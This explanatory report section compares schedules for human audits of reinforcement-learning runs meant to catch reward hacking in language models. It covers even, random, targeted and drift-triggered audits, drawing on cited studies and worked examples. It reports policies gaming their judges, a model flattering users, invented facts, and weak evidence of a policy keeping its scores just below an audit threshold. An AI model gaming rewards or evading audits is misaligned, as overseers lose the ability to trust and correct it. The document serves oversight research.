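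Bewley and Lecue had one person give feedback on two simulated tasks and stopped labelling after 100 trajectories. The agent then kept a high score on the learned reward while its true performance gradually fell. In a lunar-landing task, the learned reward favoured being close to the ground at any speed, so the agent crashed. When they spread the same budget over more of the run, the decline disappeared. Both schedules collected labels in growing batches, so the result supports continuing to label late in training but does not show that an increasing schedule beats an even one.

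### A back-loaded schedule in the worked example

The schedule below reverses the front-loaded one. The auditors in the invented run begin with 5 audits and end with 140.

| Checkpoint | Hack rate | Audits | Expected hacks among them | Chance of at least one so far | Same chance, even schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 8 | 0.008 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 12 | 0.02 | 4% | 18% |
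| 4 | 0.5% | 20 | 0.1 | 13% | 36% |
| 5 | 1% | 30 | 0.3 | 36% | 61% |
| 6 | 4% | 40 | 1.6 | 87% | 95% |
| 7 | 15% | 55 | 8.3 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 45% | 80 | 36 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 9 | 70% | 110 | 77 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 80% | 140 | 112 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The auditors have a 36% chance of seeing a hack by checkpoint 5 and an 87% chance by checkpoint 6. The chance nears 100% only at checkpoint 7, when 15% of rollouts are hacks. On average, the auditors first see a hack at checkpoint 5.6, nearly a full checkpoint later than under the even schedule.

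The back-loaded schedule is more likely to catch exploits that appear late. If the hack rate were zero until checkpoint 8 and then rose to 1%, its 80 audits at that checkpoint would have a 55% chance of finding a hack, compared with 39% for the even schedule and 11% for the front-loaded one.

Auditing late also leaves more of the budget for responding to the exploit. After checkpoint 7 the auditors have 330 audits left, compared with 150 under the even schedule and 25 under the front-loaded one. They could use them on saved rollouts from earlier checkpoints to find out when the exploit began, or to monitor a second run after a rollback.

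### The price of delay

Discovering a problem late wastes training and leaves few steps for corrections. Even extra training may not repair the policy. Wolf and colleagues found that over-optimized policies were hard to recover.

Quality can also fall much earlier than in the typical curve. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning for 476 steps. Between steps 15 and 45, its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% while the judge's reward rose. This drop came in the first tenth of the run, where the back-loaded schedule has 5 audits, too few to distinguish 50% accuracy from 33%.

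### A final acceptance check

A variant of late auditing saves most of the budget for the finished policy, to decide whether to release it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the final system with held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests, because a high reward-model score is not enough. Earlier audits cannot replace this check because they examined versions of the policy that nobody will use.

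By the 3/h rule used earlier, if 400 audits found no hacks, developers could say that the hack rate is probably below 0.75%. A badly compromised policy would almost certainly fail one of the first few audits.

The weakness of auditing late is that hacking may go unnoticed until the final check. If the auditors in the invented run reserve 400 audits for that check and spread the other 100 evenly over the checkpoints, they have a 17% chance of having seen a hack by checkpoint 5, 45% by checkpoint 6 and 89% by checkpoint 7. The final check would almost certainly stop the release, but it could not recover the training time.

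The labels for this check should also be separate from those that trained the judge. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one model as the judge and the other as a test. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in the judge's scores stopped carrying over to the test model's scores.

Separate labels do not help if the people who provide them share the judge's bias. Lambert also describes the April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which flattered users to an extreme degree. When one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model endorsed the idea. Preference data that overweights supportiveness can reinforce such behaviour, and auditors with the same preferences might have approved those answers.

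## The case for an even or random schedule

Front-loaded and back-loaded schedules work well if the exploit appears when most of the audits happen, and badly otherwise. Developers who don't know when it will appear can spread the audits evenly, which limits the harm from a wrong guess. Choosing audits at random also makes it impossible to predict which rollouts people will check, which matters if training could teach the policy to avoid the checks.

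### Spacing checks when the onset is unknown

Suppose auditors can make k checks in a run of T steps, an exploit can begin at any step, and any later check is certain to find it. The checks divide the run into k + 1 gaps, including those before the first check and after the last. An exploit that begins just after a check goes unnoticed until the next check or the run ends, so the longest it can go undetected is the length of the longest gap. The gaps add up to T, so the longest is at least T/(k + 1), and it equals T/(k + 1) only if all the gaps are equal. Even spacing therefore minimizes the longest time an exploit can go undetected.

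With 9 evenly spaced checks in a run of 1,000 steps, an exploit goes unnoticed for at most 100 steps. If the auditors instead check every 50 steps and finish at step 450, an exploit that begins just afterwards goes unnoticed for the remaining 550 steps.

Even spacing also gives the best average if the exploit is equally likely to begin at every step. It then falls in a gap of length g with probability g/T and waits g/2 steps on average for the next check, so the average undetected stretch is

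(g_1² + g_2² + … + g_(k+1)²) / 2T.

This comes to 50 steps for the even schedule and about 163 for the early one. The result depends on the team having no information about the onset. A team that knew when exploits usually emerge in its environment could do better by concentrating its checks around that time.

### Many small checks or a few large ones

In practice, a check can miss an exploit, so auditors also have to decide how many rollouts to examine each time. If they make k checks of n rollouts each, the budget fixes kn, so larger checks mean longer waits between them.

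Suppose the hack rate jumps from zero to h and stays there. By the earlier detection formula, each check then finds a hack with probability q = 1 − (1 − h)^n. The first check comes half a gap after the onset on average, and the auditors can expect to miss 1/q − 1 checks before one succeeds, each costing another gap. The average delay is therefore

(T/k) × (1/q − 1/2).

For 500 audits in 1,000 steps, ignoring the possibility that the run ends first, the formula gives these delays:

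| Checks | Audits per check | Steps between checks | Average delay, 10% hack rate | Average delay, 1% hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2 | 19 steps | 199 steps |
| 50 | 10 | 20 | 21 steps | 199 steps |
| 10 | 50 | 100 | 51 steps | 203 steps |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 100 steps | 215 steps |

Frequent small checks find a common exploit much sooner than infrequent large ones, because almost any large check would find it and most of the delay is the wait for the next check. For a rare exploit, how auditors group the audits hardly matters. At a hack rate of 1%, they need about 100 audits on average to see one hack, and the budget allows one audit every two steps either way.

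The table assumes that starting a check takes no time. Suppose that drawing the sample and getting to know the current policy takes as long as 10 audits. The same working time then allows 20 checks of 15 rollouts or 10 checks of 40. The smaller checks still find a 10% exploit sooner, after about 38 steps compared with 52 for the larger ones. But they take about 332 steps to find a 1% exploit, compared with 252, because preparation takes up more of the working time.

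### Asking for labels at random

A fixed audit schedule works poorly if whatever is being audited can react to it. If a restaurant can predict that an inspector will visit every tenth day, the inspector learns little about the other nine. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz analysed a mathematical version of this problem, called label-efficient prediction, in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction* (2005).

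In this problem a learner plays n rounds. In each round it chooses one of N actions and incurs a loss between 0 and 1, but it sees the outcome only if it asks for the label, and it can ask for at most m labels. Its *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action over the n rounds. When this is applied to audits, each round is a rollout and each action is a candidate judge. The loss is 1 if the chosen judge disagrees with the gold label and 0 if it agrees.

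*Prediction Learning and Games*, a textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, sets out the method. The learner gives every action the same weight at first. In each round it picks an action with probability proportional to its weight, then flips a biased coin that comes up heads with probability ε = m/n. On heads, it asks for the label and multiplies the weight of each action i by

exp(−ηℓ_i/ε),

where ℓ_i is the loss that action i would have incurred and η sets the speed of learning. On tails, it leaves the weights alone. Dividing by ε makes up for the missing labels. If the learner sees one outcome in 20, it counts each observed loss 20 times, so its estimate of each action's total loss is right on average.

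With a suitable η, the expected regret is at most

n√(2 ln N / m).

The bound per round is √(2 ln N / m), which depends on the number of labels but not on the number of rounds. With 10 candidate judges and 500 labels, the learner's expected rate of disagreement with the gold labels is at most 9.6 percentage points above the best judge's, whether the run has 10,000 rollouts or a million. Halving that margin takes 2,000 labels.

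The coin can come up heads more than m times, so a learner with a strict budget of m labels should aim for slightly fewer. The textbook sets the expected number of labels at m − √(2m ln(4/δ)) to keep the risk of exceeding the budget below δ. For a budget of 500 labels and a risk of 5%, the expected number is about 434.

No other way of choosing when to ask can do much better than random asking in the worst case. Even with only two actions, any learner limited to m labels faces some sequence of outcomes on which its expected regret is at least 0.14n/√m. The proof uses outcomes that resemble flips of a coin whose bias is too small for m labels to reliably reveal its direction. In that example, labels from all rounds are equally informative, so a learner could do just as well by asking for all its labels at the start. It needs randomness for a different kind of sequence, in which the outcomes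 look harmless in every round when a predictable learner would ask.

Many sequences are easier than the worst case. The lower bound in *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) shrinks when losses vary little. If an action incurs a loss in about 1% of rounds, the bound is about a fifth as large as when it incurs a loss in half of them.

*Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) shows that a learner using yes-or-no predictions from a panel of experts can also use fewer labels by requesting them more often when the experts disagree. If x is the weighted share of experts who predict "yes", the learner requests a label with probability close to 4x(1 − x) when its learning rate is low. It almost always requests one when the panel is evenly split, but only 36% of the time when the split is 90 to 10. It keeps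 the same worst-case guarantee as a learner that sees every label. When one expert is better than the rest by a constant margin, it needs a number of labels roughly proportional to √n over n rounds. But it has no fixed budget, and on a hard sequence it may request labels in a large share of the rounds. Requesting labels uniformly at random is thus a safeguard against the worst case, but it can use many unnecessary labels in a run where the judges mostly agree.

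To set a constant asking rate, the learner also needs to know how long the run will be. In the textbook's method for open-ended runs, the learner divides time into periods that double in length and asks for labels at a constant rate within each. The number of labels per period can grow much more slowly than the length of the periods, so the rate may fall over time. The average regret still approaches zero.

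### When the policy reacts to the audits

The theorem allows each outcome to depend on the learner's past choices and on when it asked for labels, but not on the current coin flip. Random audits of individual rollouts satisfy this condition because the policy finishes its answer before the coin flip determines whether anyone will check it. An auditor who always checks rollouts with a certain feature violates it, because training can teach the policy to avoid that feature.

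However, regret is a poor measure of success once audits change training, because it compares the learner with the best single action on the outcomes that occurred. An early audit that removed an exploit would have changed the later rollouts, but regret doesn't include that change. A learner could let the policy deteriorate and still have low regret, as long as no single judge would have scored the deteriorated rollouts much better. The bound therefore leaves out the compounding benefit that supporters of early auditing emphasize.

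Comparing with one fixed action is also a problem when the judges' accuracy changes during the run. If one judge is accurate early and another late, the best single judge may be mediocre, so matching it achieves little. If engineers retrain a judge during the run, it is no longer a fixed action.

Developers would also be unlikely to pick a judge at random for every rollout, as the learner in the theorem does. They would probably keep one until new labels gave them a reason to change. The textbook calls this variant a "lazy" forecaster and gives it the same bound, but only when outcomes do not depend on the learner's behaviour. That condition fails in reinforcement learning because the choice of judge shapes the policy.

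It therefore seems better to randomize which rollouts are audited than when audits happen. If 9 checks fall at random steps in a run of 1,000, the average undetected stretch is about 91 steps, compared with 50 for even spacing, and the longest gap averages about 293 steps. In the invented run, suppose a fair coin decides whether each checkpoint gets 100 audits or none. The expected total is still 500, but the chance of having seen a hack by checkpoint 6 falls from 95% to 77%, and the chance by checkpoint 7 falls from over 99.9% to 89%. Auditors can avoid this loss by visiting every checkpoint and drawing rollouts at random there. Predictable audit dates do little harm, because a policy does not normally receive the training step as an input and so has no direct way to behave differently on those dates.

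### An even schedule in simulated control tasks

Few studies directly compare even schedules with others. When Yang, Cui and colleagues divided a preference-labelling budget over three rounds, the constant split performed about as well as the decreasing one. The other comparison is in B-Pref, where Lee and colleagues tested three schedules on four simulated tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four legs, pressing a button with a robot arm, and sweeping an object with a robot arm. They used PEBBLE, an algorithm that learns a reward model from comparisons of short clips. A program with access to the true reward answered every comparison correctly.

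All three schedules used the same total number of comparisons. The first session of the decreasing schedule was twice as large as the even schedule's, and that of the increasing schedule was half as large. The decreasing schedule followed the decaying label rate of Christiano and colleagues. In the increasing schedule, the number of comparisons at time t was roughly proportional to (T + t)/T, where T here is the length of an episode. In one of the benchmark's standard settings, with 2,000 comparisons in even sessions of 200, the decreasing schedule would start with 400 comparisons and the increasing schedule with 100.

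Neither alternative did better than the even schedule overall. Lee and colleagues ran each schedule ten times and plotted learning curves with standard deviations, but they report no numerical effect size or significance test. The comparison therefore supports the even schedule as a sensible default, but it is not good evidence that the others are worse.

Timing may also matter less in PEBBLE than in language model training. Each time the reward model changes, PEBBLE rescores all the agent's past experience and keeps learning from it, so a late label can correct the reward for early behaviour. GRPO and similar methods do not normally go back to old batches.

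The choice of clips for the teacher to compare seems to have mattered more than the timing of the comparisons. On the four-legged task, choosing pairs the reward model was uncertain about produced better results than choosing pairs at random. This is evidence against random selection, at least when the labels are used to train a reward model and the teacher makes no mistakes.

### Frequent small penalties or rare large ones

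When audits correct rewards, developers also have to decide how heavily to penalize the hacks they find. Economists have studied the same choice in law enforcement. In Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the probability and severity of punishment. In the simplest version of this model, a 2% chance of a fine of 50 should deter as well as a 20% chance of a fine of 5, because the expected fine is 1 in both cases. Developers with a small audit budget could then compensate with large penalties.

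Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply this reasoning to a game between a solver and an auditor. If the auditor never checks, the solver gains by misbehaving. If the solver misbehaves, checking is worthwhile, but if the auditor always checks, the solver behaves and the checks become a waste. No predictable choice is stable for both sides. The only balance is for the auditor to check at random with probability

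Ω / (r_A − r_M),

where Ω is the solver's extra gain from misbehaving, r_A is its reward for good or unchecked work, and r_M is its reward when the auditor catches it. If misbehaviour gains 3 points and being caught costs 60, the auditor should check 5% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues caution that training will not necessarily settle at this balance, and they go on to study rewards that change during training. Their auditor is also a model in training, with costs and rewards of its own, not a person with a fixed number of checks.

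Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested the trade-off between frequency and severity in actual training runs. The policy was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the judge was a reward model built on the same base. Two reward models built on 8-billion-parameter bases supplied the gold labels in place of human auditors. Each run had 600 steps of 512 rollouts, about 307,000 in total.

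Wang and colleagues put the judge's score and the gold score on a common scale. They use the term *rent* for the amount by which the judge's score exceeds the gold score. Their *capture index* measures how much of the policy's improvement is illusory:

1 − (gain in gold score)/(gain in judge's score).

An index of 0 means that the gold score rose as much as the judge's, 1 means that the gold score did not rise, and anything above 1 means that it fell.

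Without audits, the policy drifted gradually. In one run, the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the judge's score kept rising. The capture index in that run rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, and the final index averaged 0.41 over three random seeds. The spacing argument fits such drift less well than it fits a sudden exploit, because the drift has no clear starting step. Human auditors might also have struggled to notice it. When Wang and colleagues asked about studies, laws and companies that do not exist, the trained policies invented details 97% of the time, up from 83% before reinforcement learning. An auditor who did not check facts could easily mistake these answers for good ones.

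In the audited runs, every rollout had the same probability p of being audited throughout training. An unaudited rollout received the judge's score, while an audited one received the gold score minus a fine of F times any rent above a tolerance. Wang and colleagues set the tolerance so that 10% of the starting model's outputs exceeded it. They compared audit probabilities of 2%, 5% and 20%, with F set to 50, 20 and 5 respectively, so that pF was always 1.

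The main measure was how often two Gemma models, which played no part in training, preferred the final policy's answer to the starting model's on 300 prompts. The gold score was no longer an independent test, because audits put gold scores into the training reward. The table gives averages over three seeds, or two for the run that audited everything.

| Condition | Rollouts audited | Approximate number of audits | Fine F | Win rate | Capture index |
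|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 0 | none | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Random | 2% | 6,100 | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Random | 5% | 15,400 | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Random | 20% | 61,400 | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Random, gold score only | 5% | 15,400 | 0 | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 25,200 | 20 | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Everything | 100% | 307,200 | 0 | 75.7% | −0.26 |

Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones. The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit probability (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Wang and colleagues had chosen the measure and the decision rule in advance, and each Gemma model analysed separately gave a similar slope. Auditing 2% of rollouts halved the capture index but improved the win rate by only 0.6 percentage points over no audits.

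This may be partly because rare large fines make training erratic. The lowest advantage, or reward relative to the other rollouts for the same prompt, was −28.7 with 2% audits, −7.5 with 20% and −1.3 with none. A few heavily fined rollouts therefore dominated some of the updates. Rescaling the rewards within each prompt's group of rollouts, which the algorithm did not do, might make training less sensitive to large fines.

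More frequent audits also put more gold scores into training, which could improve the policy without any deterrence. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues ran 5% audits that replaced the judge's score but imposed no fine. These raised the win rate by 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 points when a fine was added, so the fine appears to account for most of the benefit at that rate. They did not repeat the comparison at 20%, where gold scores made up four times as much of the training signal.

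The experiment kept the expected fine constant but not the number of audits, so the 20% condition used ten times as many audits as the 2% condition. The 5% condition gave the largest improvement per audit, about 0.28 points per thousand audits over no auditing, compared with 0.10 at 2% and 0.08 at 20%. Most of the total gain came between 2% and 5%. The results concern how often to audit and how predictable the audits should be. They give no direct evidence for auditing early or late, because the audit rate never changed during a run.

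They also do not extend easily to human budgets. Five hundred audits would cover about 0.16% of the rollouts in one of these runs, so the fine would have to be about 614 to keep the expected fine at 1. If the problem with large fines is that they make training erratic, a team with so few audits would probably do better to use them to detect exploits or repair the judge than to impose very large fines.

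### Random and targeted audits

The targeted condition used a second judge, built on a Llama model. Auditors, again simulated, checked a rollout whenever the main judge's score exceeded the second judge's by more than a fixed threshold. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold to select 5% of the starting model's outputs.

Targeted auditing produced the highest win rate of any partial audit, 2.3 points above random audits at 5%. But the confidence interval for that difference runs from −1.0 to 5.3 points, and the targeted runs used more audits. The improvement per thousand audits was 0.26 points for targeted audits and 0.28 for random ones, practically the same rate.

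As the policy changed, the two judges disagreed more often, and the rule selected 8.2% of rollouts over the run instead of the planned 5%. At that average rate, a fixed budget sized for 5% would have run out about three fifths of the way through. Random audits at a constant rate avoid this problem because the number of audits is predictable. However, the rise in disagreement may have been a useful warning, and a team with the budget for more audits might have wanted them at that point.

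With targeting, the policy can also learn to avoid audits by keeping its disagreement scores below the audit threshold. Economists look for this kind of avoidance in tax records, where reported incomes sometimes cluster just below the level at which a higher rate begins. Wang and colleagues applied the same test, called bunching analysis, to the disagreement scores of rollouts after step 100. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores outside a narrow window below the threshold, then compared the number of rollouts inside the window with the number the curve predicted.

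Under targeted audits, the window contained 3.7% more rollouts than predicted, with a confidence interval from 0.1% to 7.5%. Under random audits, where there was no threshold to avoid, the excess was 0.1%. The difference was 3.6 percentage points, but its interval includes zero (−0.2 to 7.6), so this is at most a weak sign that the policy had learned to stay just below the threshold. The share of rollouts above the threshold rose during training, so the policy was not avoiding audits on a large scale.

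## The case for auditing more when drift signals rise

An even schedule assigns the same number of audits to every checkpoint, whatever happens during training. In the invented run, it uses 200 audits on the first four checkpoints, which together contain fewer than 0.5 hacks on average. Supporters of an adaptive schedule would save most of those audits until a drift signal suggests that the judge has become less accurate.

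Auditing more when drift signals rise is most attractive when nobody can predict when hacking will start. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same 4-billion-parameter model against judges with different built-in biases. In the six runs that led to hacking, it began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. Audits concentrated around either step would have been badly timed for the other run. *SimHack* tries to forecast the onset before training begins, whereas a drift signal responds to the run in progress.

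### A trigger, step by step

With the 500 audits of the invented run, a trigger-based schedule could work like this:

1. Before training, the team divides the budget into a base rate and a reserve. A base of 20 random audits per checkpoint takes 200 audits and leaves 300 in reserve.
2. At each checkpoint, a program computes the drift signal and compares it with a warning level, which the team has chosen from the signal's normal range.
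3. If the signal is below the warning level, the auditors check their 20 rollouts and training continues.
4. If it is above, they draw on the reserve and check many more rollouts from that checkpoint, say 200 in all.
5. They test whether the new gold labels confirm the alarm. If so, the team can stop the run, repair the judge or go back to an earlier checkpoint.
6. If the labels do not confirm it, the rate returns to 20. The team may also raise the warning level, so that the same reading doesn't set off another alarm at the next checkpoint.
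7. Near the end of the run, the team uses whatever remains of the reserve on the last checkpoints or on a final acceptance check.

It is safer to fix the size of each burst in advance than to audit every rollout above a threshold, because the number above it can grow during training. (Some schedules need no alarm at all and move audits to wherever the gold labels vary most.)

Researchers who work on data streams, where a model has to classify examples as they arrive, already use similar rules. The general algorithm in Cacciarelli and Kulahci (2023), *Active learning for data streams*, has two alarm levels. At a warning, the learner requests labels more often and starts training a replacement model in the background. If the detector then confirms a change, the replacement takes over and the labelling rate rises again. Otherwise the rate returns to its starting value. The algorithm keeps no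 labels in reserve, so several early alarms could leave none for the rest of the stream.

### Confirming an alarm

A team that reads a noisy signal many times will get false alarms. If each reading has a 5% chance of crossing the warning level when nothing is wrong, and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10 checkpoints is 40%.

The same problem affects tests on gold labels. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies monitors for AI products whose answers are scored by a language model judge. One common method compares the judge's recent scores with human ratings and repeats a standard 5% significance test whenever a new result arrives. When nothing had changed, this method raised a false alarm in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on another. Li's own test, which keeps its error rate no matter how often people check the results, raised false alarms in about 3%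 of streams.

Tests of this kind keep a running score, which starts at 1. Suppose the auditors want to know whether the hack rate has risen above 0.5%, and their alternative is a rate of about 5%. Each hack multiplies the score by 5%/0.5% = 10, and each clean rollout multiplies it by 95%/99.5%, or about 0.955. If the true rate is 0.5% or lower, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, no matter how many times the auditors check. Two hacks in the first 36 audits are enough to reach 20, as are three in the first 87. At a true hack rate of 4%, the score reaches 20 within 60 audits slightly more than half the time.

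The guarantee holds only if auditors draw these rollouts at random. If they pick the most suspicious ones, they will find more hacks than the average rate implies. They don't need a statistical test when a single audit is conclusive, such as when it shows that a rollout has overwritten its tests.

A change in the judge, rather than the policy, can also set off an alarm. If the judge is a commercial model, its provider may update it during the run, and its scores will shift even if the policy behaves as before. To tell the two causes apart, Li has the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of examples that people have already labelled. The policy cannot affect those examples, so any lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. When Li gave the judge stricter grading instructions, the method attributed the shift to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in all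 120 on the second.

That experiment used 200 labelled examples, which would be two fifths of a budget of 500. With 50 examples, rescored a quarter as often, the method detected an ordinary version update, which is a milder change, in only 7% of runs. A team that can keep one version of the judge for the whole run doesn't need to set aside labelled examples for this check.

### Repaying a burst of audits

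A team can also raise the rate after an alarm without keeping a reserve, if it lowers the rate afterwards. Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, set out a rule for doing this. The normal labelling rate is b. After an alarm it rises to b_high, then falls to b_low, and finally returns to b. To leave the total unchanged, the high rate must last for a fraction

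(b − b_low) / (b_high − b_low)

of the adjustment period.

If the base rate is 50 audits per checkpoint, the high rate is 110 and the low rate is 20, the fraction of checkpoints that can get the high rate without changing the total is (50 − 20)/(110 − 20), or one third. Over six checkpoints, the first two get 110 audits each and the next four get 20 each. That makes 300 audits, the same as six checkpoints at 50.

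The rule works only if enough checkpoints remain to offset the extra audits with smaller audits later. In the invented run, an alarm at checkpoint 5 leaves exactly the six checkpoints the adjustment needs. After an alarm at checkpoint 8, two checkpoints of 110 audits and one of 20 would bring the total to 590, which exceeds the budget. The team would have to shorten the adjustment to three checkpoints, with 110, 20 and 20 audits.

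Castellani and colleagues tested the rule on nine data streams, seven of which had an artificial change halfway through. Their classifier learned from the labels among the latest 500 examples, and each label arrived after a delay. Across all the streams, budgets and delays, methods did significantly better when they varied the labelling rate than when they kept it constant, with the same total number of labels. In some cases, the classifier was about as accurate with 5% of the stream labelled as with all of it labelled. The best setting they tried used the largest increase, to four times the normal rate for a seventh of the period, and then the mildest reduction, to half the normal rate for the rest.

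These gains came from retraining the classifier soon after the change, so they are most relevant to audits used to improve the judge. The artificial changes also favoured the rule. Castellani and colleagues say that it works well when there is a single abrupt change, but a policy in training changes continuously, and they leave continuous and repeated changes to future work.

Their results also suggest that gold labels alone are a poor trigger for extra audits when the budget is small. A detector that tracked the classifier's errors on labelled examples worked well only when at least a quarter of the stream had labels and the delays were fairly short. Otherwise it missed the change or detected it after the classifier had already recovered. Five hundred human audits would cover far less than a quarter of most training runs.

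The researchers therefore switched to a detector that needs no labels and looks for changes in the incoming data. This approach may not carry over to reinforcement learning, because the policy's outputs change whether or not it is hacking. Cacciarelli and Kulahci also note that if the correct labels change while the incoming data look the same, no detector can discover the change without collecting labels.

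Li's results are less favourable to triggers. In that study, a strong model stood in for the human, and a cheap model scored everything. The chance of sending an item to the strong model started at a low floor and rose towards 100% as evidence of a decline accumulated. This evidence came from the strong model's earlier labels, because the cheap model could not detect the decline being tested. Monitoring with this trigger cost 21–28% as much as sending everything to the strong model, compared with 43% for the most reliable constant rate. But the trigger was slower to detect a decline, and when the decline was faint, it only matched a constant rate with the same budget.

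### Quickest detection with few observations

Statisticians have studied a simplified version of the timing problem called quickest change detection. A process changes at an unknown time, and an observer wants to announce the change soon after it happens but not before. In the classic version, the observer sees every data point. Geng, Bayraktar and Lai (2013), in *Bayesian Quickest Change-Point Detection with Sampling Right Constraints*, limit the observer to N observations and let it choose when to make them. Their motivating example was battery-powered sensors, but the same mathematics applies to auditors with a fixed budget.

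The observer keeps track of a belief π, the probability that the change has already happened. If it has not, it happens in the next period with probability ρ. When a period passes without an observation, the belief rises to

π′ = π + (1 − π)ρ.

If the observer also sees a result x in that period, Bayes' rule gives a new belief of

π′f₁(x) / [π′f₁(x) + (1 − π′)f₀(x)],

where f₀(x) and f₁(x) are the probabilities of x before and after the change.

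For example, suppose that a hack rate of 0.1% has a 10% chance of jumping to 4% at each checkpoint, and that each observation is a batch of 50 audits. The chance that a batch contains a hack is 5% before the jump and 87% after it. If nobody audits, the belief that the rate has jumped rises from 0 to 19% by checkpoint 2. If auditors check a batch then and find a hack, the belief rises to 81%. If the batch is clean, the belief falls to 3% and takes another two checkpoints to climb back above 19%.

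The observer pays 1 for a false alarm and c for each period of delay after the change. With c at 0.1, ten checkpoints of unnoticed hacking are as bad as one false alarm. For an announcement in period τ, the expected cost is the average of

(1 − π_τ) + c(π_0 + π_1 + … + π_(τ−1)).

The first term is the probability that the alarm is false. The second adds a penalty for each period of waiting, proportional to the estimated probability that the change has already happened.

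To make the best decision, the observer needs to know only its current belief and how many observations it has left. Let V_n(π) be the lowest achievable expected cost with n observations left. The observer can announce a change now, at a cost of 1 − π, or wait m periods and look again, at an expected cost of

c(π_0 + … + π_(m−1)) + the average of V_(n−1)(π_m),

where π_0 is the current belief. V_n(π) is the smaller of the two, using the best choice of m. A computer can work out V_0 first, then V_1, and so on up to V_N.

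Under the best stopping rule, the observer announces a change after an observation if its belief that a change has occurred is above a threshold, which depends on the number of observations left. Otherwise it calculates how long to wait before the next observation. Geng and colleagues prove that an observer with observations left should never announce a change without taking one first. They found no simple formula for the waiting times. In a variant where the observer receives new observations at random, they say it should save them when few are left or when it is fairly sure that nothing has changed yet. Auditors following this reasoning would check little at the start of a run and more as their belief in a change rises, much as they would with a trigger.

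Bayraktar and Kravitz (2012), in *Quickest Detection with Discretely Controlled Observations*, solve the problem in continuous time. The observer can choose the time of the next observation as soon as it has made the last one, because it learns nothing in between. With a drift signal, an auditor does learn something between audits. Suppose the signal is above its warning level at 60% of checkpoints after a jump in the hack rate and at 10% of checkpoints before one. An auditor who puts the chance that the jump has happened at 19% should raise it to 58% if the signal is high and lower it to 9% if the signal is low. It would make sense to audit heavily in the first case and wait in the second, so fixing the next audit date in advance would be worse than waiting for the signal. Neither paper includes a free signal, but an auditor can use Bayes' rule to update on one as on any other evidence.

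Choosing observation times well can matter when observations are scarce. For one setting that Geng and colleagues simulated, their approximations give an average delay of about 44 steps with an observation at every step and about 96 with one every 11 steps. A well-timed schedule with few observations can recover part of that difference. Bayraktar and Kravitz prove that the lowest achievable cost approaches the cost of continuous observation as the number of observations increases, so the possible gain from good timing shrinks as the budget grows.

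The theory assumes one sudden change, known probabilities before and after it, and that observing the process does not affect it. In practice, hack rates can rise gradually, auditors do not know in advance what rate an exploit will reach, and audits that correct rewards alter the run. The formulas are therefore more useful for understanding what makes a schedule good than for calculating one.

### Signals that might track drift

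A frozen judge that is not used in the reward can score the same rollouts as the main judge. The signal is the average difference between their scores. If the policy learns to exploit a weakness that only the main judge has, the difference grows.

Wang, Hao and colleagues built a nearly ideal case. One judge scored answers against a rubric, and another checked for a feature such as self-praise or particular words. The training reward was the rubric score plus 0.5 if the feature was present. The average difference between the reward and the rubric score is therefore half the share of answers with the feature, so a difference of 0.1 means that 20% of answers have it. A real frozen judge would have its own biases and might share the one that the policy exploits. The experiment also cannot show how early the difference gives a warning, because the researchers used it in defining onset.

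The other detectors tested saw the prompts, answers and combined scores but not the separate rubric score. The best was an AI agent that compared early and late checkpoints, formed a theory about the exploit and then searched for the step where it began. Its estimates for the six runs were off by an average of 20 steps. General coding agents were less reliable, and one dated an onset to step 158 when the reference was step 460. Two monitors that examined each step separately raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

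The successful agent had an advantage over a trigger because it could look at rollouts from after the onset. Wang, Hao and colleagues also made this comparison only on runs that contained hacking, so it does not measure false alarms in clean runs. An agent like this may be more useful after an alarm, for helping auditors choose which saved checkpoints to examine.

Disagreement among several judges is another possible signal. Suppose each judge's error on an answer is a shared part plus a part of its own. The spread of their scores depends only on the separate parts, so if every judge overrates an exploit by two points, their average is two points too high but the spread does not change. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point geometrically and notes that searching for high-scoring answers can exploit the shared error. It also cites an earlier finding by Gleave and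 Irving that choosing language-model comparisons by disagreement among reward models did no better than choosing at random.

Training can exploit such shared errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average verdict of four language models from different developers on solutions to school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, then fell with more training while the average verdict kept rising. The experiment did not use disagreement as a warning signal, but it shows that different models can all give higher scores to worse answers. High disagreement is still a reason to audit, but its absence is only weak evidence that the judges are right.

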